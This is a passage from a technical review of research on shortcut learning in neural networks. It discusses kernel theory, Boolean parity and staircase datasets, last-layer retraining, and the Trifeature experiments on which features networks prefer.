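The linear theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it does not show that the network weighs the two hidden values correctly. Written in terms of those values, the prediction in step 4 is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂. With equal means and an amplification ratio of 64, the amplified value gets 4,096 times the weight of the other, which is far from the optimal classifier. The network is unbiased in the theorem's sense because rescaling does not change the shape of its prediction function in step 6. The spread of the data, which the small-covariance assumption removes, more likely explains why real linear networks are nearly unbiased. With some spread, the training examples show how each value separately relates to the label, and the best linear fit can undo the amplification.

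Another limitation is that the kernel stays fixed during training, so the theory cannot describe a network that develops new features. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) make this objection in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. On a Colored MNIST task, they observe that networks learn colour quickly and the digit becomes dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut bias, while using smaller batches weakened it. A theory of smooth training with a fixed kernel cannot account for the effect of batch size. However, their alternative also makes a strong assumption, that the network starts with separate parts for the core and spurious features.

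### Shortcut learning without margin maximisation

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the same theory to study a different cause, the number of examples that follow the spurious feature. In this paper, "feature" means an eigenfunction of the kernel, which is a function that a network can learn, not a property of the input.

Their data consist of Gaussian clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Cluster k holds a share π_k of the data and has its centre at μ_k. V is the variance within clusters, averaged over the data. For a linear network whose cluster centres are perpendicular, the eigenvalue of the direction towards cluster k is

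λ_k = V + π_k‖μ_k‖²

The error along this direction shrinks as exp(−ηλ_k t), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Networks therefore learn the directions of large clusters first. After training on squared error, the size of the weight on direction k is

|w_k| = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

For a cluster with 95% of the data and another with 5%, both with centres at distance 1 from the origin, the formula gives:

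| Average variance V | Weight, 95% cluster | Weight, 5% cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 10.2 |

When the points within each cluster are spread out, the large cluster dominates even after training has finished, whereas without spread the small cluster has as much influence as the large one. Lim and colleagues call the earlier theory's small-covariance assumption somewhat risky because real data are widely scattered, and they point out that it would make the weights independent of cluster size. They found the same dependence on variance when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in a plane.

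Lim and colleagues also question an explanation that Puli and colleagues proposed in 2023, that a main cause of shortcut learning is the tendency of training to favour the classifier with the largest margin. This tendency arises under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which keeps falling as outputs grow. Squared error has no such tendency because it penalises outputs that overshoot the label, yet the weights in the table come from squared error. Lim and colleagues then analyse a remedy that adds a penalty of (λ/2)f(x)² for large outputs, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Under squared error, the penalty divides every weight by 1 + λ and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Under cross-entropy, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to the one that squared error gives.

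This seems to be a sound argument that shortcut learning does not require margin maximisation. Hermann and colleagues' experiments also support it, since their networks were trained on squared error. Margins may still matter under cross-entropy, where the penalty did move the boundary.

The two papers define shortcuts differently, which is why linear networks are unbiased in Hermann and colleagues' paper but learn shortcuts in Lim and colleagues'. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best linear classifier's reliance when they measure bias. The weights in the formula above are those of the best linear fit to the training distribution, so Lim and colleagues' linear network would have a bias of zero on this measure. Its reliance on the large clusters comes from the composition of the data and the limits of linear functions, not from a bias toward available features.

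### Measuring availability in a trained network

Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability where no designer has set it. They compute the kernel K of an actual network on 500 training images and ask how well a labelling g (a list of −1s and +1s) lines up with its leading eigenvectors:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. When the researchers added a patch to the corner of MNIST digits as a spurious feature, its availability grew, as expected, as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. On a version of Colored MNIST, the colour labelling scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher on the measure than the true labels, depending on the loss.

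The evidence from photographs is weaker. For Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues based the "shortcut label" on a pretrained ResNet-18's test predictions rather than on the background. They gave each group the label the network predicted for most of its images, which was +1 for waterbirds on water and −1 for everything else. The network's agreement with this labelling was about 83%, against 82% with the true labels. On CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The shortcut labelling was almost guaranteed some advantage, because it came from the network's own predictions.

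These labellings had higher availability than the true labels, by 0.015 to 0.018 on Waterbirds and by 0.016 to 0.026 on CelebA. Class imbalance could explain most or all of this gap. In the Waterbirds training set, 23.2% of the images are waterbirds and 22.0% are waterbirds on water, so the shortcut labelling is slightly closer to labelling every image a landbird. If the kernel's leading eigenvector were constant across images, this difference in balance alone could raise A by up to about 0.025. The same calculation gives a similar figure for CelebA. The labels in the MNIST datasets are nearly balanced, so those results do not have this problem.

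Lim and colleagues report a case in which the imbalance distorted the measure. They shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. Its final predictions were closer to the background than to the true labels, yet the background had the lower availability. This happened because the network first learned to call every image a landbird, and the true labels were closer to that answer than the background was.

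Which feature is more available also depends on the network's starting weights. In a set of dog and cat photographs where colour was correlated with species, colour was more available to a ResNet-18 with random weights, but species was more available to one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, adopts Hermann and colleagues' definitions of predictivity and availability but notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. Researchers have variously defined a simple feature as one that needs few linear pieces, varies slowly across inputs, requires few parameters, or is easy to decode before training. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, though not in specially constructed ones.

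His own datasets use a feature's length to control its availability, or how easy it is to extract. Each feature is a string of d bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden subset of half the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A network has to discover which bits matter, and the number of possible subsets grows from 252 for 10 bits to 184,756 for 20. Flipping the value with a fixed probability sets exactly how predictive the feature is.

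On these data, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) handled noisy features better than fully connected networks did, but handled long features worse. The fully connected networks improved steadily on long features as the training set grew. The balance between predictivity and availability therefore seems to differ between architectures. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and was trained with a different learning rate and stronger regularisation.

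## Boolean datasets that follow two features through training

Most of the experiments so far compare finished networks, so they cannot show whether a spurious feature replaces the core feature or only delays it. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) introduces a dataset to study this, which encodes features in strings of bits, like Paren's later data. It contains one core and one spurious feature, and the researchers measured both throughout training.

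### How the dataset works

Each example is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1, made up of c core bits, s spurious bits and u irrelevant bits. A function f_c of the core bits determines the label. A function f_s of the spurious bits gives another +1 or −1. With probability λ, the program picks a random list on which the two functions agree; otherwise, it picks a random list on which they disagree. The predictivity of the spurious feature is therefore λ.

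The two groups of bits are linked only through the label, and the design generally meets Nagarajan and colleagues' five conditions for a task that should be easy. Hermann and Lampinen's 32-bit vectors also pair an easy feature with a hard one, but in this dataset the designer can vary the difficulty of both widely.

### Parity and staircase functions

Qiu and colleagues use two families of functions. A parity function multiplies its bits together. A staircase function adds up x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, then takes the sign of the total, with zero counting as +1. The number of bits is the function's degree. For degree 3 the values are:

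| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity | Staircase total | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 3 | + |
| + | + | − | − | 1 | + |
| + | − | + | − | −1 | − |
| + | − | − | + | 1 | + |
| − | + | + | − | −3 | − |
| − | + | − | + | −1 | − |
| − | − | + | + | 1 | + |
| − | − | − | − | −1 | − |

The first bit alone matches the staircase in six of the eight rows, but it matches the parity in only four, which is no better than guessing. Any set of bits that leaves out even one of the parity's bits also predicts it no better than guessing, so a network that has found nine of the ten bits in a parity does no better than one that has found none. Paren summarises earlier work by Barak and colleagues, who found that standard networks need a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to the degree. For most of that time, the loss curve shows no progress.

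A network gets partial credit for each term of a staircase that it learns. It can learn x₁ first, which makes x₁x₂ easier to learn, and so on, so the training time grows only polynomially with the degree. A higher degree therefore means a harder function within each family but not across families, and a staircase of degree 14 can be easier than a parity of degree 10. Difficulty here means how long gradient descent takes, whereas for the slab datasets it means the number of pieces in the decision boundary.

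### Two curves for each feature

The core correlation is the average of f_c(x) · sign(h(x)) over uniformly random lists, where h(x) is the network's output. It is 1 if the network's answer always matches the core feature and 0 if the two are unrelated. A correlation of r corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + r)/2, so 0.95 means 97.5%. The spurious correlation is the same average with f_s in place of f_c.

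The two features disagree on half of these lists, where the network's output can match only one of them. The two correlations therefore cannot add up to more than 1. When the core curve rises towards 1, the spurious curve has to fall, even if the network retains everything it learned about the spurious feature.

For this reason, Qiu and colleagues also compute a decoded correlation, which measures decodability on a scale from 0 to 1. They refit the last layer with logistic regression to predict one of the features. They fit on up to 2,000 examples and test on the same number of others, all from data in which the features are uncorrelated.

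The main experiments use a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained by SGD on cross-entropy. Every step uses fresh examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising. The standard cases pair a parity of degree 4 with one of degree 10, and a staircase of degree 7 with one of degree 14. In each pair, the lower-degree function is the spurious feature and λ is 0.9.

### Why the easier parity comes first

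With two parities, the network first follows the spurious one almost completely and learns the core one later. Qiu and colleagues trace this order to the gradient at the start of training:

1. Take a hidden unit whose weights are all +1. It is active when most of the bits are +1, so it computes a majority vote.
2. The gradient for its weight on bit j depends on the average of label × x_j over the lists that activate it.
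3. If j is a core bit, label × x_j is the product of the other c − 1 core bits, because x_j times itself is 1. If j is irrelevant, it is a product of c + 1 bits.
4. Let ξ_k be the correlation between the majority vote and a product of k bits. The core bits then stand out from the irrelevant ones by ½ · |ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}|.
5. The label agrees with the spurious parity only part of the time, which weakens that signal by a factor of 2λ − 1. The spurious bits stand out by (λ − ½) · |ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}|.

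The size of ξ_k falls roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) when k is small compared with n, so a lower degree gives a much larger signal. The formula requires an odd number of bits, but the experiments on complexity used 20, so the table below gives its exact values for 21 bits and a core parity of degree 10.

| Degree of spurious parity | Spurious signal ÷ core signal at λ = 0.9 | λ at which the signals are equal |
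|---|---|---|
| 2 | 278 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.82 |

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for a different model. In that model, the network learns the spurious feature faster if the feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α corresponds to λ. If α is 0.9, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

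The formula describes only the first step. Qiu and colleagues prove that a network can go on to learn the spurious parity, but their proof covers only a procedure that trains one layer at a time.

### How much the spurious feature delays the core feature

The researchers counted the epochs (here, blocks of 10,000 examples) until the core correlation reached 0.95, over 30 runs per setting. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one slowed learning noticeably.

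The strength of the correlation, λ, had little effect on training time up to about 0.8, but training time rose steeply above that. With unlimited data, the spurious feature only delayed learning of the core feature, which the network eventually learned perfectly even at a λ of 0.99.

The delay follows from the way cross-entropy weights examples. If one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible and the rest has learned nothing, then with λ = 0.9 the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that matches the spurious feature. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This is 0.1 for the 90% of examples where the features agree and 0.9 for the other 10%, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an untrained network. The gradient towards the core feature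 is thus 0.36 times what it would be without the correlation, or 4λ(1 − λ) times in general.

| λ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gradient | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. The gradient for the spurious feature may exceed the one for the core feature only above a certain λ, and a network may find it harder to unlearn a strongly correlated feature. The first reason could produce a threshold near 0.8 for a spurious parity of degree 8, but not for one of degree 4, whose signal is already stronger than the core feature's above 0.52. The shrinking gradient seems a better general explanation. It shrinks slowly at first and then collapses, which could look like a threshold in a plot of training times.

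A delay in learning the core feature becomes a lasting failure when data or training time runs out. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many parity runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the initial weights.

Paren's parity data show a similar failure with several spurious features. He combined five weak features, each 60% predictive, with one strong feature that always gives the label. A majority vote of the weak features is right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both of his architectures reached about 99.9% training accuracy but struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits.

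When the weak features had only two bits each, this failure began at 14 bits. Paren's result doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because shorter weak features also shorten the whole input, which leaves fewer bits to search. Qiu and colleagues kept the total length fixed. The apparent conflict with the finding that simpler spurious features do more harm may therefore come from this difference in input length.

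*The Rich and the Simple* uses the same Boolean dataset and reports that Adam learns the core feature better than SGD does.

### A proof for the simplest case

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a network through an extended period of ordinary training, with both layers trained together. Their core feature is the exclusive-or of two bits (a degree-2 parity), and their spurious feature is a single bit.

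Early on, the weights on both features grow at a similar exponential rate, but those on the spurious feature have a large head start. Once the spurious weights are big enough, the network confidently fits the majority examples, and the gradient for the core feature almost vanishes. Accuracy approaches 100% where the features agree and 0% where they disagree. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the exclusive-or without the spurious bit.

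The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of disagreeing examples shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows. It also covers only a limited training time, so it does not contradict the eventual success at λ = 0.99. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of disagreeing examples, some units learned the core feature later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar say they formally prove the first of Qiu and colleagues' findings, that easier spurious features slow the learning of the core feature, but their proof covers only one pair of features and does not compare spurious features of different difficulty. They support the separation of neurons and the persistence of the spurious feature only with simulations.

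### Separate neurons, and a feature that stays

In the trained Boolean networks, the hidden units fell into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious bits and one with large weights on the core bits. Almost all units in the spurious group stayed there until the end of training. The core group formed from units that had not specialised in the spurious feature early in training. Qiu and colleagues found the same division in a four-layer network, where core units in one layer took their input mainly from core units in the layer below.

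A unit that has specialised in the spurious feature stays specialised in it. If its weights on the core bits are too small to affect whether it is active, its average gradient on those bits is zero, given some simplifying assumptions. The unit also takes up capacity, so a very small network might never learn the core feature.

Later in training, the spurious feature's decoded correlation depended on λ. When λ was about 0.6, the correlation declined as the network learned the core feature. When λ was high, the correlation stayed high through long training, even with a penalty on large weights.

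The loss function explains much of this. The output can be written as γ_c · f_c + γ_s · f_s, where each γ is the network's weight on a feature. For λ = 0.9, the γ_s that minimises the loss is 2.20 when γ_c is 0, 1.28 when γ_c is 2, and about 1.1 when γ_c is 5 or more. Under the paper's own loss function, the best γ_s approaches ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)) as γ_c grows without limit, although the paper states that it goes to zero. The spurious weight settled at this same value in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point example. At λ = 0.6 the limit is only 0.20, which fits the fading the researchers saw.

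Once γ_c is larger than γ_s, the spurious feature affects only the network's confidence and not its answers, as in the four-point example.

### Why last-layer retraining works here

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed last-layer retraining, the remedy called DFR in the benchmark comparisons above, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). As *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it, engineers first train a network in the standard way, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a separate dataset in which all groups are equally common.

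This can work only if the frozen layers already represent the core feature, and it works best if the last layer can turn the spurious feature down without losing the core one. Separate groups of units make this easy. Qiu and colleagues compared the average last-layer weights of the two groups before and after retraining:

| | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious |
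|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Balanced data has a λ of 0.5, where the best γ_s is zero, and the weights on the spurious units did fall almost to zero. Retraining on the original data also reduced them relative to the core weights, but far less. Qiu and colleagues report that this second retraining, with a heavy penalty on large weights, still made the network noticeably more robust.

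Retraining helped most early in training, when the hidden layer already represented some of the core feature but the output still followed the spurious one. If the network has not yet learned the core feature, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.9 by moving a small share of the data from the majority to the minority cuts the best γ_s by about half, from 4.6 to 2.2.

Last-layer retraining cannot supply a core feature that the network has not learned, even where the explanation for why it works holds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining could raise worst-group accuracy on medical data, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

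### When early mistakes do not identify the minority

Last-layer retraining needs group labels to balance its data. Other remedies try to avoid this need by using the network's early behaviour. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, then gives the examples it gets wrong more weight when training a second network. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARE, which separates examples by the network's outputs early in training. Both methods assume that the network learns the spurious feature first, in which case its early mistakes are on the examples where the two features disagree.

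The assumption holds when the parities differ greatly in degree. In that case, the spurious correlation spikes early, and both methods identified the minority examples well. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that the first network must train long enough for the spurious feature to dominate, because the network's earlier mistakes may have little to do with the minority examples.

Qiu and colleagues then built the "hard staircase" dataset, for which there is no good point to stop training. It has 60,000 examples, a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14 and a λ of 0.9. The first bit of each staircase has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label, so neither feature is easier to start learning. The network learns both staircases at the same time, and its early predictions depend on both.

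The researchers scored each method by its Jaccard score, the number of minority examples it selects divided by the number of examples in either the selection or the minority. Suppose, for illustration, that the early network misclassifies 60% of the 6,000 minority examples and 12% of the 54,000 majority examples. JTT would then select 3,600 minority and 6,480 majority examples, for a score of 3,600/12,480, or 0.29. In the experiments, the score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point.

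A second dataset repeats the test with images. It joins a photograph of a cat or dog, the core feature, to one of a truck or car, the spurious feature, with a λ of 0.95. The core correlations at the end of training were:

| Dataset | Trained without the correlation | Standard training | After last-layer retraining on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Cats and dogs with vehicles | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

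The other remedies in this comparison all did worse than standard training, scoring at most 0.28 on the staircase and 0.15 on the images. Last-layer retraining improved both results but did not fully undo the harm from the correlation.

The counterexample is a convincing warning because the spurious feature did harm even though the network didn't learn it first. It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the overlap in learning. Even without the correlation, the networks misclassified 12% to 15% of new examples. When the core feature is this hard to learn, a list of mistakes will contain many majority examples, whatever the order of learning. A dataset with the same overlap and an easier core feature would separate the effect of the overlap from the effect of the difficulty.

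### Comparing the curves with Waterbirds and composite images

Qiu and colleagues plotted the same curves for Waterbirds and for composites of digits and vehicles, using a ResNet-50. They judged the curves similar enough for the Boolean data to serve as a proxy. For the composites, they kept cars and trucks as the core feature and used three spurious features of increasing difficulty: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and dresses and coats. In networks trained from random weights, the harder spurious features did less damage, as in the Boolean data.

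This parallel weakens with pretrained networks. Their decoded core correlation was high from the start, and on the composites they were much less sensitive to the difficulty and strength of the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, networks with random weights did not learn the core feature. The Waterbirds curves that resemble the Boolean ones therefore come from networks that could already represent birds, and they provide little evidence about how a network first learns the two features.

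The researchers also looked for separate groups of neurons in the image networks. They refitted the last layer once for each feature and counted the units that received large weights:

| Dataset | Units for the core feature | Units for the spurious feature | Units for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Composites | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

These small overlaps are close to what chance would produce. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units before its last layer, and two random selections of 135 and 72 would share about five. For the composites, the expected overlap is about three. Removing the shared units lowered the decoded correlations by at most 0.055, so the last layer can decode either feature without them. That is enough for last-layer retraining to work, but it is much weaker evidence of separate subnetworks than the weights in the Boolean networks, where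 each unit's inputs show which feature it serves.

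## Shape, texture and colour before and after training

Boolean data has no visual structure, so it cannot show how networks treat features such as shape and colour. Hermann and Lampinen had already studied these features in 2020, using images of simple shapes. They tested which features a decoder can read from an untrained network, and how training the network to classify one feature changes which features can be read. Most of their comparisons cover only the network before and after training, while later studies followed many checkpoints.

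### The two image datasets

Each image in the Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The program draws the shape inside a 128 × 128 square, rotates it by up to 45 degrees either way and places it at random in a 224 × 224 image. It then adds the texture, rotated separately, and the colour. A patch of at most 10 × 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart. The dataset contains 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images in all.

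*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) and *SynCo* (2026) still use the Trifeature dataset, pairing its images to test methods that learn from two inputs at once.

The second dataset has only two features. It uses a type of figure that the psychologist David Navon introduced in 1977 to study whether people see a whole before its parts. A large letter, the "shape", consists of small copies of a different letter, the "texture". Each of the 650 combinations is drawn at five positions, for a total of 3,250 images.

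Hermann and Lampinen wanted networks that recognise a feature in any setting, so they held out three values of each feature. For a colour task, the network trained on seven colours combined with seven shapes and seven textures. The validation images had the same seven colours, but the shape, the texture or both were absent from training. There were 3,430 training images and 3,570 validation images, ten for each allowed combination. They repeated this with five choices of held-out values.

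Two convolutional networks were trained from random weights, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. AlexNet is an older design that ends in three fully connected layers. Training lasted 90 passes through the data, and the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy was kept.

A reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper worried that AlexNet, with 61 million parameters, would overfit such small training sets. This seems a minor problem, because nearly all of those parameters are in the fully connected layers, and the researchers had cut the two hidden ones from 4,096 units each to 29 for Trifeature. They also chose checkpoints by their accuracy on unseen feature values, which works against memorisation.

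### What a decoder can read before training

Hermann and Lampinen trained their linear decoders on images in which the features were uncorrelated. They tried 36 combinations of training settings for each decoder and reported the best validation accuracy. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time on Trifeature, which has seven classes per task, and 4.3% on the Navon letters, which have 23.

In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Decoders identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the Navon letters, they identified shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy each from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with about 25% from ResNet-50.

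Random weights can produce useful features because a random network's output still depends on its input. AlexNet's last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers, enough to retain a lot of detail about an image even without training to select it. Accuracy fell in the fully connected layers that follow. Some of that fall could come from compressing the activations into 29 random units, but Hermann and Lampinen leave the effect of layer width open.

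*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) argues, for tasks on digits, that decoding results count as evidence of learning only when compared with two baselines, a network with random weights and a decoder applied directly to the input. Hermann and Lampinen used only the first. The second would be informative for colour because changing an object's colour changes the average red, green and blue values of the whole image, which a linear decoder can compute from the pixels. The perfect score for colour may therefore be due mostly to the images rather than the network.

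The order of the three features was the same in both architectures and in every AlexNet layer the researchers examined. But they kept the starting weights fixed across these experiments, so they probably tested only one random set of weights per architecture.

### Enhancement and suppression

Hermann and Lampinen call a feature enhanced if a decoder's accuracy on it is higher after training than before, and suppressed if that accuracy is lower. They trained networks to classify one target feature while the other features carried no information about the label.

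Training made the target feature easier to decode wherever its decodability was not already at the maximum, and the feature could then be decoded well from every layer tested. Training partly suppressed the non-target features, which remained decodable above chance. Their decodability was highest in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and declined from there towards the output. The pattern was the same for both datasets and both architectures.

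So a network trained on shape still carries some information about colour, even though colour is useless for its task. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for a convolutional network trained to classify images of clothing, each in one of ten colours. A linear decoder could read the colour from the network's activations even when colour was random with respect to the label. The paper proposes decoding from quantities that reflect how the network's output responds to its input, in order to separate the features a network uses from those that are merely decodable. Colour was decodable from these quantities only to the extent that it mattered for the task.

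*Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”*, the separately published appendix to the 2020 paper, reports that the researchers normalised images by the mean and spread of the training data for trained networks but gave untrained networks the raw images. This difference changes which units are active, so it could affect whether a feature appears enhanced or suppressed after training. It cannot explain why shape was easier to decode from networks trained on shape than from networks trained on colour, because both received normalised images. The effect of the training task is therefore well supported, but the exact amount of suppression is less certain.

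### When two features predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen then correlated pairs of features. In one version, they gave each shape a partner colour at random, such as red for triangles and orange for trapezoids, and chose the probability that a shape appears in its partner colour. At 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest are each given another colour at random. At 0.1, the features are uncorrelated, because there are ten colours. At 1, each feature determines the other. They used 4,900 images for training and kept the same correlation in the validation images, so they could not tell from validation accuracy which feature a network had learned.

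When the probability is 1, two features predict the label perfectly and the network can use either or both. One always became much more decodable than the other. In both architectures, colour dominated shape and shape dominated texture, the same order as their decodability before training. The researchers did not pair colour with texture, so the full ranking is inferred from two comparisons.

The weaker feature sometimes ended up less decodable than it had been in the untrained network, although it always gave the right label. The appendix shows that this depended on the layer and the pair:

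| Redundant pair | Where the weaker feature was suppressed |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape, AlexNet | Shape, in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer |
| Shape and texture, AlexNet | Texture, in the last convolutional layer only |
| Colour and shape, ResNet-50 | Shape, in the layer after the final pooling step |

Hermann and Lampinen's decoding results give indirect evidence about which features these networks rely on. A network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so a network that classified images by shape alone would need shape to be linearly decodable from that layer. When shape can be decoded only poorly from that layer and colour almost perfectly, the network cannot be relying on shape alone. Hermann and Lampinen did not measure reliance directly with a conflict test, such as showing these networks triangles in the trapezoids' colour.

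In another experiment, one feature always predicted the label and a second matched the label with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppression of the second feature stayed roughly constant until its correlation with the label was very high, and the feature was slightly enhanced only at a probability of 0.9. ResNet-50, which Hermann and Lampinen tested at six probabilities, behaved similarly. They had expected the second feature to become steadily more decodable as its correlation with the label rose.

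A flat curve makes sense if the classifier has learned the target feature, because the second feature then adds no information at any of these strengths. The rise at 0.9 suggests that the classifier still makes some use of the second feature during training when that feature is reliable enough. Similarly, in Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data, the spurious feature faded when its predictivity was about 60% and persisted when it was high.

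### Can an untrained network predict what a trained one will prefer?

Features that were easier to decode before training were also the ones the trained networks preferred, so Hermann and Lampinen suggest analysing untrained networks to predict, with little compute, which features a model might use.

The reviewers of Hermann and Lampinen's paper disagreed about how much this shows. One recommended rejecting it because the three features are not equally difficult. A classifier can recognise colour from single pixel values, but it has to recognise shape despite rotation and texture from statistics over a region. The reviewer thought difficulty alone would predict nearly all the results. Another replied that ease of learning was one of the things under study, and a third wanted an added condition with two equally easy features. The meta-review recommended the paper but listed two open concerns,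 which were the uncontrolled difficulty and whether the results transfer to realistic data such as ImageNet.

Even if the objection is right and difficulty determines both initial decodability and later preference, initial decodability is still useful for predicting that preference without being its cause. But Trifeature has no setting that makes colour harder or shape easier, so it cannot show whether initial decodability itself affects preference. The datasets that adjust availability come closer to testing this.

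Later results also suggest that the prediction is less general. Lampinen trained networks to identify colour, shape and texture together in similar images, then measured how much of the variance in their activations each feature explained. Convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a layer's input bypass it) represented colour most strongly. ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first and shape last. On images with three objects, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Colour was the easiest feature in both studies, but the order of shape and texture depended on the images and the task.

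One reviewer found the preference for shape over texture worrying, because earlier work had reported that networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that earlier finding. It tested networks on images altered to keep only one type of cue. Accuracy fell least when only shape remained, fell more when only texture remained, and almost collapsed when only colour remained. Colour ranked last in this test but first on Trifeature, probably because colour seldom identifies an object in ordinary photographs, whereas it identified the label perfectly in the correlated Trifeature images. A ranking from Trifeature should therefore not be assumed to hold for photographs.

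### An easy feature against a more reliable one

On the images, at least one feature was always perfectly predictive. To see what happens when none is, Hermann and Lampinen used their 32-bit vectors. The first 16 bits contain the easy, linear feature, and the other 16 contain the hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two of the bits. The program builds each example as follows:

1. Choose the label, with half of all examples labelled 1.
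2. For each half of the vector, copy the label and flip the copy with a probability of one minus that feature's predictivity.
3. Draw 16 bits at random from all those for which the feature has the resulting value.

The hard feature's predictivity was always 0.9, while the easy feature's varied from 0.5 to 1. The researchers trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature carried no information.

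When the easy feature was weakly predictive, the network relied on the hard one. It relied more on the easy feature as that feature became more predictive. When the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8, the network already preferred it, even though the hard feature was right 90% of the time.

This preference lowers accuracy even on the training distribution. The two features' errors are independent given the label, so the hard feature alone is right on 18% of examples (0.9 × 0.2) and the easy feature alone on 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The best classifier therefore follows the hard feature whenever the two disagree. It is right in 69% of those cases and 90% of the time overall, compared with 80% overall for a classifier that follows the easy feature.

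The training set was small, but it contained enough information to identify the hard feature. The correct pair of bits agrees with the label on about 230 of the 256 examples, while an irrelevant pair agrees on about 128, with a standard deviation of 8. There are only 120 possible pairs, so a program could easily find the right one by checking them all, but gradient descent does not search this way.

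More data might still have changed the result. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that the feature a network relies on can change at a certain training-set size, and that the switch away from a spurious feature comes earlier if that feature is noisier. Its theory treats learning as compression, in which a learner uses a fixed number of bits to describe a feature and more bits for every label the feature leaves uncertain. An easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and a hard feature with 0.9 leaves about 0.47. Over 256 examples, the hard feature would thus save about 65 bits. If describing it takes more than 65 extra bits, the learner would use the easy feature at this size but switch to the hard one with enough additional data.

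In a related calculation by LaBonte and Muthukumar, which uses an idealised model of one neuron, the weight on a noiseless XOR feature eventually exceeds the weight on an easy spurious feature, whatever the fixed strength of the spurious correlation. The preference at 0.8 is good evidence that ease can outweigh predictivity, but this calculation is another reason to think the preference may not persist with large training sets.

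Decoders could read the easy feature fairly accurately from the last hidden layer even when it was useless for predicting the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. To check whether the hard feature was present in a form that a linear decoder misses, the researchers also trained decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples, but these did only slightly better than linear ones.

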